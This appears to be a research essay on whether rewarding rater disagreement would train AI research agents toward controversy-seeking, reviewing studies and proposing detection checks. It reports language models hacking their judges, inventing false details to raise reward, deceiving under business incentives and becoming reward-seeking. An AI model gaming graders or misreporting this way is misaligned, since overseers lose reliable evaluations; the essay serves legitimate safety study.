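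Not every such experiment finds an effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a business incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before any further training. Rewarding it for business outcomes did not clearly increase that rate, and the estimated rises were at most 8 percentage points. Training it towards honesty with an outcome reward lowered the rate to 40%. None of these experiments exactly replicates El and Zou's, and they differ in how much training the models received and how often the models deceived to begin with.

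Evidence from social networks of AI agents is also mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents strayed further from their stated personas after receiving many upvotes, although they might also drift over time without them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that, on another network, 80% of the accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement from their other posts, while the remaining 20% got far more from their toxic ones. If a research agent's proposals vary in the same way, training could find the few kinds of provocation that work even if provocation fails on average.

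### How an expert panel differs from an audience

An expert panel is small, and the people running it know who the experts are and can ask for their reasons. Each expert also has to score every proposal they receive, whereas social media users choose whether to react, and those with strong views react most often. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, asked 432 people to pick a news article and say whether they would like or share it. About half of those on the far left and far right said they would, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

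D'Ignazi and colleagues then tested what happens when a ranking gives these reactions extra weight. They had 1,534 people read from lists of articles that changed as readers responded. In one version, only clicks counted and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a click followed by a like or share counted as much as 101 ordinary clicks, and left, centre and right readers each had their own list. Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on their own side's most extreme articles about 20% more often in the second version. The two versions differed in both weighting and lists, and simulations suggest that the separate lists mattered more than the extra weight.

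Using the mean rule to combine an expert panel's scores avoids this problem, because a moderate rater's 6 has the same weight as an enthusiast's 10. A champion rule brings the problem back, because one rater's intense approval outweighs rejection by the other four.

The three proposals from the earlier calculations show the similarity. Suppose raters gave no scores and instead reacted only to proposals they would have scored 9 or 10. The solid proposal A would get no reactions, while the contested insight B and the provocation C would get two each. If raters also posted an angry comment on any proposal they would have scored 1 or 2, and these comments counted as reactions in its favour, C would get five reactions and B would still get two.

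This reply is strong on incentives but weaker on who is reacting. An expert's high score is still a judgment of quality, and an expert who has to defend it in writing has good reason not to reward a proposal that is merely provocative. Much of that protection depends on how developers run the panel. A rater who scores hundreds of anonymous proposals without giving reasons risks little more than someone pressing a like button. An agent trained on a champion rule also needs only one admirer to earn its reward, while an author on social media usually needs many to reach a large audience.

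Replacing the experts with language models could weaken the protection further. *Polarization by Default* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google consistently selected more polarized content when curating social media posts. This result may not apply to scoring research, since the models that Bao and colleagues tested on scientific ideas gave cautious scores near the middle of the scale. A developer would need to test for this tendency before using such models as raters.

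## What have idea-generating models learned when trained on a judge's score?

Several research groups have used a judge's scores to train or steer language models that propose research ideas. Their experiments are closer to the training of a research agent than video games or social media are. Depending on the experiment, the judge rewards a high average review score, distance from earlier work, similarity to a published paper, or one researcher's taste. None of these systems uses a variance bonus or a champion rule over expert ratings. A preliminary search found no published training runs that do, but it may have missed some, and companies may use rewards they never describe. Controversy-seeking by research agents is therefore still a prediction. The experiments do show what idea generators learn when a judge's score is an imperfect guide to an idea's quality.

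### Average review scores

*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) built a judge that follows the mean rule. The judge is a small language model trained on 24,445 records of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 to predict a paper's average reviewer score from its abstract. On 100 submissions from 2025, it correctly predicted whether the average was above 5.5 in 72% of cases, compared with 65% for human researchers with reviewing experience and 53% for GPT-5.

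AlphaResearch uses this model as a filter. OpenAI's o4-mini proposes a way to improve an algorithm, and the system drops the idea if its predicted score is 5.5 or lower. Otherwise o4-mini writes the program and the system runs it. In one test the filter rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 failed to run and 43 ran successfully. The system never trains o4-mini on the scores, so o4-mini has little chance to learn the filter's weaknesses. The system also judges whether an idea was good by the program's result.

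A filter like this would probably reject the divided proposal from the opening example, which had an average score of 5.

Developers can sometimes replace reviewers' opinions with results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas that had competed on the same benchmark. They trained a small model to predict which idea in each pair had done better, and it was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. They also trained a version to explain its predictions. With reinforcement learning alone, it consistently hacked its reward and left its reasoning incomplete, even though every prediction had a known right answer, so they had to train it on worked examples first.

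Some alignment research agents already use benchmark results to improve their methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents propose ways to correct faults such as deception, train a model for about half an hour, check its safety scores and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. An agent in this setup gains nothing from proposing methods that experts disagree about, but the setup requires a benchmark.

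### Distance from earlier work

One experiment rewarded a sign of originality, much as a variance bonus would. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas unlike the existing literature. For each idea, the system retrieved four related papers and measured the cosine similarity between their text and the idea's, where 1 means the text vectors point in the same direction. The model earned one point if the average similarity was below 0.5 and another for using the right format.

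The model's average novelty score rose from 49.4 to 62.1. When asked for a way to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA, the model originally suggested combining two established methods. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer" with a "differentiable physics engine" and a module for estimating uncertainty.

The researchers regard the second answer as more original and more specific, and it may be. But any text different enough from the four papers would have received the same reward, whether or not the design could work. The models they tested were already weak on feasibility, with the best scoring only 22.9 out of 100. Rewarding novelty alone would not train a model to propose more feasible ideas.

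### Matching a published paper

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) had a judge check whether a proposed idea matched a published one, rather than whether it was good and new, because they reasoned that language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty. They took papers accepted by ICLR and NeurIPS, kept roughly the top half by review score, and extracted the question each paper set out to answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model only these questions, and it proposed a way to answer each one. A language-model judge compared each proposal with the paper's actual idea and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 if it didn't.

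The generator learned several ways to earn the reward without proposing an idea that matched the published one. Some outputs were far too long, some were vague and generic, and others contained a lot of specific detail unrelated to the question. Some contained no idea at all and instead prompted the judge to supply one. The judge, which had been given the published idea, then generated its own idea, scored it as a match to the paper, and rewarded the generator for it.

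A human rater can make the same mistake with an ambiguous proposal, by imagining the best version of it and scoring that.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and several quite different designs. They compared these on 177 outputs from their own training runs, including hacked ones. Seven experts had labelled the outputs as matching or not. *Precision* is the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward, and *recall* is the share of deserving ideas that received it.

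| Design of the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between texts, measured numerically | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| One model making a single decision | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| A simulated peer review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two models that debate and a third that decides | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A reduced version of the final design, with only one model analysing the idea, reached a precision of 0.906. Changes that closed some loopholes could also open others. The simulated peer review, for example, led the generator to manipulate how novel its ideas appeared.

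Perfect precision on this test is limited evidence because the final judge rewarded so few outputs. The published figures imply that about 56 of the 177 outputs were true matches and that the final judge rewarded about 17 of them. The single-decision judge rewarded about 27 true matches and 5 false ones, so the final judge avoided about five mistakes. A judge whose rewards were wrong 16% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting 17 out of 17 right. Salimi and colleagues also refined their designs on the same 177 outputs, so the precision may not hold for the new outputs a generator produces during training.

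Even so, training against the final judge seems to have produced better ideas. Experts scored answers to 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. The trained model scored higher than the untrained model for novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 vs. 3.29). Some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model picked the most novel of ten attempts for each question.

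Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals resembling well-known work over ones that would change a field. A contested insight that no accepted paper contains would get a reward of 0.

### One researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to suit individual researchers. They gathered 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models each propose one idea per request. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. Three language models also rated the ideas on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each rater, and used each reward model to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to generate ideas.

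During training, the generator writes eight ideas for a request. A second model rewrites each of them in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unsupported certainty while trying to preserve the scientific content. The reward model scores the rewritten version, so that a persuasive style alone doesn't earn anything. A quality judge, which is the same for every researcher, then rates the idea from 0 to 4 on whether it is faithful to the evidence, novel, feasible, significant and coherent. The reward is

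reward = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty.

Each of the five quality penalties is (4 − rating)/4, so a rating of 0 on one quality subtracts a full point. That is a lot compared with what the generator could gain by matching a rater's taste. Over all of training, the average taste score rose by 0.57 to 1.13 points for the three generators with published figures.

The two PhD researchers compared their own generator's ideas with GPT-4.1's. One preferred their own generator's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. Coin tosses would produce a combined score of at least 36 of 60 about 8% of the time. The three language models preferred their own generators' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs.

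Gu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the OpenAI language model whose preferences this generator had learned, judged these comparisons, and no human took part.

| Part removed | Pairs in which Terra preferred the full system, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Reward model for Terra's taste | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

The first result is surprising, because Terra nearly always preferred the ideas from the full system. Without the quality judge, the generator was trained only to match Terra's predicted preferences, subject to the format and length penalties. If the reward model had predicted those preferences perfectly, adding quality penalties could only have moved the generator away from what Terra preferred. Most likely, the generator trained without the judge had learned to produce ideas that the reward model scored highly but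 Terra disliked.

The generator without the taste score won 25 of its 76 comparisons with the full system, while the one without the quality judge won only 7. Most of the ideas' appeal to Terra seems to have come from general quality, and some from personal taste.

The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker. If rewriting made no difference, the full system would still win at least 45 of 76 comparisons about 7% of the time. Rewriting is also a limited defence against controversy-seeking, because it could tone down a proposal's language, but a claim like "hidden goals are a myth" is provocative in any wording. If a proposal is ambiguous, the rewriter might choose one reading and so supply the idea that the generator left out, as Salimi and colleagues' judge did. Gu and colleagues say that the rewriter's ability to preserve content needs more testing.

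TIGER also shows that models can learn to exploit differences in taste. Each of its three language-model raters compared ideas from the generator trained on its own taste with ideas from each of the other two generators, after neutral rewriting. In all six combinations, the rater preferred its own generator's ideas, choosing them in 19 to 29 of 30 comparisons. A generator trained on one rater's taste lost some appeal to the others, which a champion rule would permit. The raters wouldn't necessarily have rated the other ideas poorly, since they only had to choose between two.

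### Persuasive detail

An idea generator can also mislead a judge by sounding well informed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for features that raise a reward model's scores but that a more careful judge doesn't prefer. One language model suggested features, and others rewrote answers so that the two versions differed in the feature and as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues then compared the reward model's scores with the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

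Researchers tested Skywork-V2-8B, which topped a leading benchmark for reward models. When questions asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding specific but false details to the answers raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Claude preferred the falsified answers only 16% of the time. On some topics, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words, a flaw that would have been hard to anticipate.

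This may help explain Wen and colleagues' (2024) finding, cited by Wang and colleagues, that training on human feedback can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The reward model itself may encourage a model to invent details. In a research proposal, the model might invent a pilot result or a gap in the literature. TIGER's faithfulness penalty targets both, and its neutral rewriting removes some of the false confidence. But a judge that works only from the text can't always tell which details are false.

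A model that learns shortcuts to a higher reward may still appear to be improving. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models could exploit small flaws in the reward. The models learned shortcuts such as claiming too readily that their answers were correct, and in some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or rose as they used the shortcut more often.

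### How unrewarded habits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a habit can spread even though the reward never mentions it. Suppose s measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. If the way of measuring the trait stays fixed, then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

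The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to become more probable. It is a term in the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

Suppose a fifth of an agent's proposals contain a sweeping claim. If a training step makes those proposals 10% more probable on average, and the rest 2.5% less probable, the share with sweeping claims rises from 20% to 22%. This can happen if sweeping claims are more common among the proposals that earned higher rewards, even if the claims didn't cause those rewards. A few good ideas that happen to include sweeping claims could start the process.

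Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Following a suggestion had often meant answering correctly, so training reinforced it.

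Rewarding disagreement could spread vague or provocative wording in the same way, even to proposals that would have divided experts for good reasons anyway.

### Learning what the grader wants

A more capable model might learn something more general than a set of habits, such as *reward-seeking*, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so it may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, without considering the grader.

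Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking by training two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users or developers who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader rewarded, the model gave more weight to the grader's preferences than to those of the users or developers.

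They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The late versions tended to side with the grader more than the early ones did. The versions' preferences between users, developers and a fictional regulation changed much less. In two further tests, the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task at any cost. The early version's honesty depended on this much less.

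The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why training might have this effect. Tracking the grader reliably earns a high reward under almost any reward function, so it should keep working when the task changes. *Physics of RL* reaches a related conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which parts of training make a given trait more common.

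The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, but it makes it risky to assume that every research agent will become reward-seeking.

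Højmark and colleagues' models acted on a preference they had only read about in documents. A research agent that had read about its developers' plan to reward disagreement could, in principle, start writing to divide its raters before it received any bonus for disagreement. It would then need less trial and error to become controversial. It might also write sound, agreeable proposals whenever it believed a different rule applied.

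### What a disagreement reward would add

Every judge in these experiments made mistakes that a generator could learn to exploit. A disagreement reward computed from several reward models would also reward the mistakes themselves. Suppose five raters agree about a proposal, but the model of each rater makes an independent error, typically of about one point. The mean rule mostly averages these errors out. A variance bonus of one standard deviation would add 0.84 points on average, and a champion rule would add 1.16, even though the raters agree.

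TIGER's figures suggest that such errors could account for a large part of the spread. The first PhD researcher's reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas that researcher preferred 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's model was right about 74.7% of the same pairs. For the second researcher's preferences, that researcher's own model was right 80.0% of the time and the first researcher's model 74.6%. Each model was therefore wrong about at least a fifth of its own researcher's preferences, and predicted them only a little better than the other model did. When two such models score an idea differently, the difference may simply be due to an error by one of them.

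Using language models as the raters would not solve this. Reward models trained on language models' ratings predicted the first researcher's preferences between 54% and 67% of the time, and the second's between 46% and 62%. The comparison isn't exact, because those models were also given a summary of the literature, which the models of the human researchers were not. Still, disagreement within a panel of language models would be a poor guide to where these two researchers disagree.

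An agent trained on such a reward would probably learn to produce whatever made at least one reward model overrate a proposal. The existing experiments suggest this might be excessive length, irrelevant detail, invented evidence, or a gap that the judge fills in. These may well be easier to learn than the provocative claims a human panel might reward. It is harder to predict whether the agent would go on to exploit real differences between experts, because none of these systems kept collecting scores from human experts during training.

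There are also reasons to expect better results. Experts found Salimi and colleagues' trained model more novel and more effective than the original, and TIGER's quality judge seems to have prevented most of the damage from an imperfect model of taste. Both generators were small by current standards, and a stronger agent might have less need to imitate contested insights. But a quality judge protects contested insights only if it can recognise them. Salimi and colleagues' most precise judge failed to reward 70% of the ideas that deserved it, even though it could compare them with the right answer.

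## How would controversy-seeking show up in ratings and text?

Suppose three proposals about hidden goals each get scores of 9, 9, 3, 2 and 2. One is a contested insight, one is a provocation, and one is so vague that raters imagine different projects. No statistic calculated from these scores can distinguish the proposals, so a team needs more than one set of scores.

Seven checks could help detect controversy-seeking. A team would probably start by tracking the agent's scores during training to see whether there is anything to investigate. The other six checks apply to individual proposals, and the table shows their expected results for a contested insight and its four imitations.

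| Check | Contested insight | Taking a side | Provocation | Ambiguity | One rater's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Score again later | Split remains | Split remains | Split remains, or fades with the surprise | Split may shift | Split remains |
| 3. Restate the claim | Same claim | Same claim | Same claim | Different claims | Same claim |
| 4. Clarify the claim | Split remains | Split remains | Split remains | Split shrinks | Split remains |
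| 5. Use neutral wording | Split remains | Split remains | Split often shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| 6. Ask a held-out panel | Similar split | Similar split | Similar split | Similar split | No enthusiast |
| 7. Read the reasons | A dispute about a new claim | Arguments older than the proposal | Boldness and tone | Different projects | One rater's special interest |

Taking a side is the hardest kind of gaming to catch, because the results look like those of a contested insight until someone reads the raters' reasons.

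### Check 1: follow the scores across training

Developers can look for controversy-seeking by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model usually saved at intervals during training. They give each checkpoint the same research questions and have the same raters score the proposals in random order, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. They then plot the mean score, the standard deviation, and the share of proposals that received both high and low scores. The warning sign is that scores spread out and cluster at the two ends of the scale while the mean stalls or falls.

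An agent that made honest progress, from solid proposals like A to contested insights like B, would also lower its mean score and widen the spread. So this check can only show that the other checks are worth running.

A change of topic can also cause a false alarm. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among 2026 papers that averaged about 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. The data can't show whether the papers or the reviewers' standards differed, and a team whose agent had drifted between topics would be equally unable to tell. Fixed research questions limit the drift. Adding the same few old proposals to every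 round would show whether the raters had become harsher or more divided.

The scoring scale can also exaggerate disagreement. Huang notes that ICLR reviewers in 2020 could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8. With no score between 3 and 6, a mild difference of opinion can look like sharp disagreement. Raters should also score before they talk to each other or hear from the author. Huang cites a finding that disagreement between ICLR reviewers falls by about 9–10% after authors reply to the reviews.

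Between human panels, a team could use a model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built one that turns random noise into a score in small steps. Running it 32 times on one answer gives 32 possible scores. They tested it on answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers with both low and high ratings, and for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other.

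The clusters therefore carry some information about human disagreement, but false alarms are common. Given how often people disagreed in this dataset, nearly half of the answers with clustered predictions would have had human ratings within a point of each other. The predicted spread also reflects the model's uncertainty. On one benchmark, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points when Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of decisions with the most uncertain predictions. So a rise in predicted spread might just mean that the agent's writing had become unfamiliar to the model.

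### Check 2: score the same text again

Several weeks later, the same raters score the same proposals again, mixed in with new ones to make the repeats harder to notice. If each score is a stable opinion plus a random error, subtracting a rater's first score for a proposal from the second cancels the opinion and leaves only the difference between the two errors. Half the average squared change therefore estimates the variance of the error, and the rest of the original variance is stable disagreement.

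Raters in other fields often agree with themselves more than with each other. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 79 people scored the value of pharmacists' interventions in German hospitals, and 61 of them scored the same cases again after 14 days. The raters agreed poorly with each other but were fairly consistent with their own earlier scores. Consistency also varies from person to person. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, three raters scored medical imaging papers twice, and their reliability ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

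Disagreement can be stable, though, even when it comes from ambiguity rather than substance. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds of an answer departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs, although the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the answers themselves. Yet people were less likely to reject their own earlier answers on these pairs. They seem to have kept to different readings, so an ambiguous proposal can pass a check for stable disagreement.

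A rater may also change a score for a good reason. A new idea can look absurd at first and plausible a month later, but the formula would count the change as error. A different false alarm arises if the team re-scores only its most divisive proposals. The spread of their scores will probably shrink even if nothing has changed, because random error helped make them look so divisive. Re-scoring the unaltered text gives the later checks a useful baseline. Clarifying or rewording a proposal should shrink the spread by more than re-scoring alone does.

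### Looking for patterns without re-scoring

If raters can't score everything twice, a team can look for patterns across raters. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts which crystal in each of 200 pairs had the flatter electronic band, a feature linked to superconductivity and magnetism. Excluding ties, the experts' majority choice agreed with a numerical flatness score on 83% of pairs. The researchers wanted to know whether the disagreements on the remaining pairs were random mistakes or came from a criterion the experts shared.

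Suppose two experts each depart from the numerical score on 20% of pairs. If these departures are independent mistakes, the experts should disagree with each other on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs, the share where exactly one of them departs from the score. If they disagree less often, they must be departing from the score on the same pairs more often than chance would produce. Actual disagreement was below the rate expected from independent mistakes in 44 of the 45 pairings of experts.

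That count is weak evidence by itself, because experts may make mistakes on the same pairs if those pairs are hard for everyone. Okabe and colleagues simulated experts who found some comparisons difficult but shared no criterion, and 4–9% of the simulations also reached 44 of 45. The size of the gap was better evidence. When the researchers grouped comparisons by difficulty, the experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points less often than expected if their mistakes were independent. The average gap in the simulations was 3.6 points, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5. The researchers also estimated that about 5% of the labels in a separate training set were mistakes (95% interval 0.8% to 9.2%), while 21% of the votes collected with those labels disagreed with the score.

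This study tested whether experts shared a disagreement with a formula. It didn't test whether they divided into camps, but a team could use similar reasoning to check whether the same raters keep siding together. An agent that keeps returning to an old dispute should split the panel the same way each time, while contested insights on different questions should often split it in different ways. Raters with similar tastes may also side together over honest work, so the team would need to compare which raters side together before and after training.

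### Checks 3 and 4: restate the claim, then clarify it

Before giving a score, each rater writes one sentence stating the proposal's central claim and another describing a result that would count against it. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then sorts the statements by meaning. Raters should describe the same claim if the proposal is a contested insight and different claims if it is ambiguous. If everyone can repeat the claim but nobody can think of a result that would count against it, the proposal may be an empty provocation.

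Raters should write these sentences before scoring because an explanation written afterwards may just justify the score. Some false alarms will remain, since a new idea is hard to summarise and a rater from another specialty may misunderstand a clear proposal. The team should therefore check whether the different readings match the scores. Ambiguity probably explains the split if the raters who gave a 9 describe one project and those who gave a 2 describe another, but probably not if the readings are unrelated to the scores.

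The team then writes a clear version of each reading and has raters score them all, because a single version might supply an idea that the agent never had. Raters should mostly agree about each clear version if ambiguity caused the split, and should keep disagreeing if the proposal is a contested insight.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a similar approach on two simpler tasks, judging the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments. It measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context reduced the measured ambiguity by 21% and 26%. For the most disputed tenth, adding guidelines drawn from discussion between raters reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%. Measuring uncertainty alone would miss some ambiguous proposals, because raters can be confident in different readings.

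Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2% and 4%. So a small increase after clarification isn't suspicious, and may mean that raters can now see what they object to. Disagreement can also fall without gaming, because a clearer argument may win over sceptics, and an honest but badly written insight will lose whatever disagreement came from the writing. It helps to check whether some raters still score a proposal highly once its meaning is clear, as they should for an insight but not for an empty proposal.

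### Check 5: use neutral wording

For this check, an editor rewrites the proposal in neutral language, much as Gu and colleagues' system did during training, and the team compares each rater's scores for the two versions. If the wording caused the split, supporters' scores should fall and opponents' scores should rise, so the change in spread matters more than the change in the average. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to test AI reviewers, by altering a proposal and measuring how far its score falls.

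The main risk is that the editor weakens the claim along with the language. A contested insight may be a bold claim, and a cautious paraphrase would remove what experts disagree about. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should restate each version's claim and confirm that the two claims match. A claim can also remain provocative after honest editing, so provocation isn't ruled out if raters still disagree after the edit.

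Counting promotional words would take less work, but it may not work as well. Xu and colleagues counted them in paper titles using a list of 139 words and found no relationship with a topic's acceptance rate. They compared topics, so they could have missed an effect on individual papers.

### An invented example

The three proposals that each scored 9, 9, 3, 2 and 2 show how checks 2 to 5 work together. The numbers below are invented. In this example, the same five raters score every version without remembering their earlier scores.

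| | Contested insight | Provocation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 9, 9, 3, 2, 2 | 9, 9, 3, 2, 2 | 9, 9, 3, 2, 2 |
| Check 2: scores six weeks later | 9, 8, 3, 3, 2 | 8, 9, 2, 2, 3 | 6, 9, 2, 6, 3 |
| Estimated error variance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Check 3: restatements | All agree | All agree | Two readings, and one rater finds no claim |
| Check 4: scores after clarification | 9, 9, 4, 3, 2 | 9, 8, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 |
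| Check 5: scores for neutral wording | 8, 9, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 9, 8, 3, 2, 3 |

Two raters change their reading of the ambiguous proposal when they re-score it, but this error accounts for only about a quarter of the original variance of 10.8. The restatements show that some raters imagined a detector and others a study of how goals form. When the team writes out both projects, each gets middling scores with a standard deviation of 0.6, and no rater is enthusiastic about either.

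Clarifying the provocative proposal barely changes its ratings, because every rater already understood it. The neutral version says that the researchers will re-examine two famous examples of hidden goals to see whether the tests created them. With this wording, both supporters lower their scores by four points and all three opponents raise theirs by two, so the standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 0.5. The raters had disagreed mostly about the promise to end a whole field of research, which the project had no way to keep.

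Ratings of the contested insight still have a standard deviation of about 3 after every check. A proposal that took a side in an old dispute could produce the same numbers, so the team can't be sure it has found an insight. Disagreement about real proposals would also have several causes at once, and the spread in their ratings might shrink a little at each step.

### Check 6: compare with a held-out panel

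A held-out panel consists of raters whose scores never enter the reward. The team chooses them at random from the same pool as the other raters and has both panels score proposals from each checkpoint. This is the best way to detect an agent that has learned one rater's taste, because the held-out panel is unlikely to include anyone who shares it.

One proposal isn't enough to show this. Even if a fifth of all experts would love a contested insight, a new panel of five could easily include none of them. But if ten proposals each had that much appeal, the chance that none of the ten new panels would include an admirer is about 1 in 70,000.

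If reward models supply the agent's scores, a held-out panel of people can also show whether people disagree where the models predict they will. A language model might make the panel cheaper. In the study of crystals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sided with the majority of experts on 25 of the 27 pairs where that majority disagreed with the numerical score. But it agreed with the experts somewhat less often than they agreed with each other.

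Two honest panels will often disagree. Huang describes a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers and reached different decisions on 23% of them. Grant reviewers may be even less consistent. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 scientists per proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, meaning a fifth of the variation in those averages came from consistent differences between proposals. The warning sign is therefore a gap between panels that grows during training.

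Measured agreement can also fall because the proposals have become more alike. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee found in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that, under many conditions, estimates of agreement are likely to be zero when a sample includes only proposals of similar quality. If training makes all of an agent's proposals about equally good, raters may stop agreeing on how to rank them without becoming more divided about any one proposal. The team should therefore track the spread of each proposal's scores as well as agreement on the ranking.

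### Check 7: read the reasons

Raters write down why they gave each score, and someone who hasn't seen the scores sorts the reasons. Supporters and opponents of a contested insight should refer to the same new claim and disagree about whether it is true or important. In the hidden-goals example, both groups would discuss whether a model must keep checking that it is safe to act. Raters of an ambiguous proposal will describe different projects. Supporters of a provocation may praise its boldness without mentioning the method, and a rater's special interest may appear only in that rater's reasons.

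To detect side-taking, the team should also ask raters where they stand on the field's main disputes before they read anything. If those answers predict the scores and the reasons add nothing new, the proposal probably just takes a side. Some contested insights will also divide raters according to their existing positions, so the team has to ask what the proposal adds to the dispute.

Differences in emphasis are normal even for good work. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that grant reviewers often disagree systematically because they stress different aspects of quality. To test whether a disagreement is reasonable, one can show raters each other's reasons without names and ask whether they make sense. Chew and colleagues found that people in such a review accepted about 90% of the answers and explanations, although some people were much stricter than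 others.

Word-counting software is a poor substitute for reading. Forscher and colleagues counted words in nine categories, such as praise and criticism, in written reviews of NIH proposals. With three reviewers, the reliability of these counts was essentially zero, and the researchers estimated that reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Each reviewer used similar language for different proposals, so the counts mostly reflected who wrote the review.

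If the agent writes out its reasoning before its proposal, the team can check whether that reasoning discusses raters instead of the research problem. A mention of raters isn't necessarily bad, since an agent may expect reviewers to ask for a control experiment and add one, as a careful scientist would. A plan to include a claim because half the panel will hate it is much stronger evidence of controversy-seeking. The team can conclude little from finding no such plans, because training can make divisive writing more common without any explicit reasoning about raters.

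### How many raters and repeats?

The number of raters depends on what the team wants to measure. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* describes the standard calculation for an average score. To estimate it to within L points with 95% confidence, a team needs

number of raters = (1.96 × standard deviation / L)².

Estimating the average rating with a margin of error of one point takes 6 raters for a typical ICLR paper, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, but 42 for the divided proposals above. Funding agencies use far fewer than 42. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of their practices, cites an NIH simulation that found four reviewers to be ideal, though even four would be hard to achieve across the whole agency.

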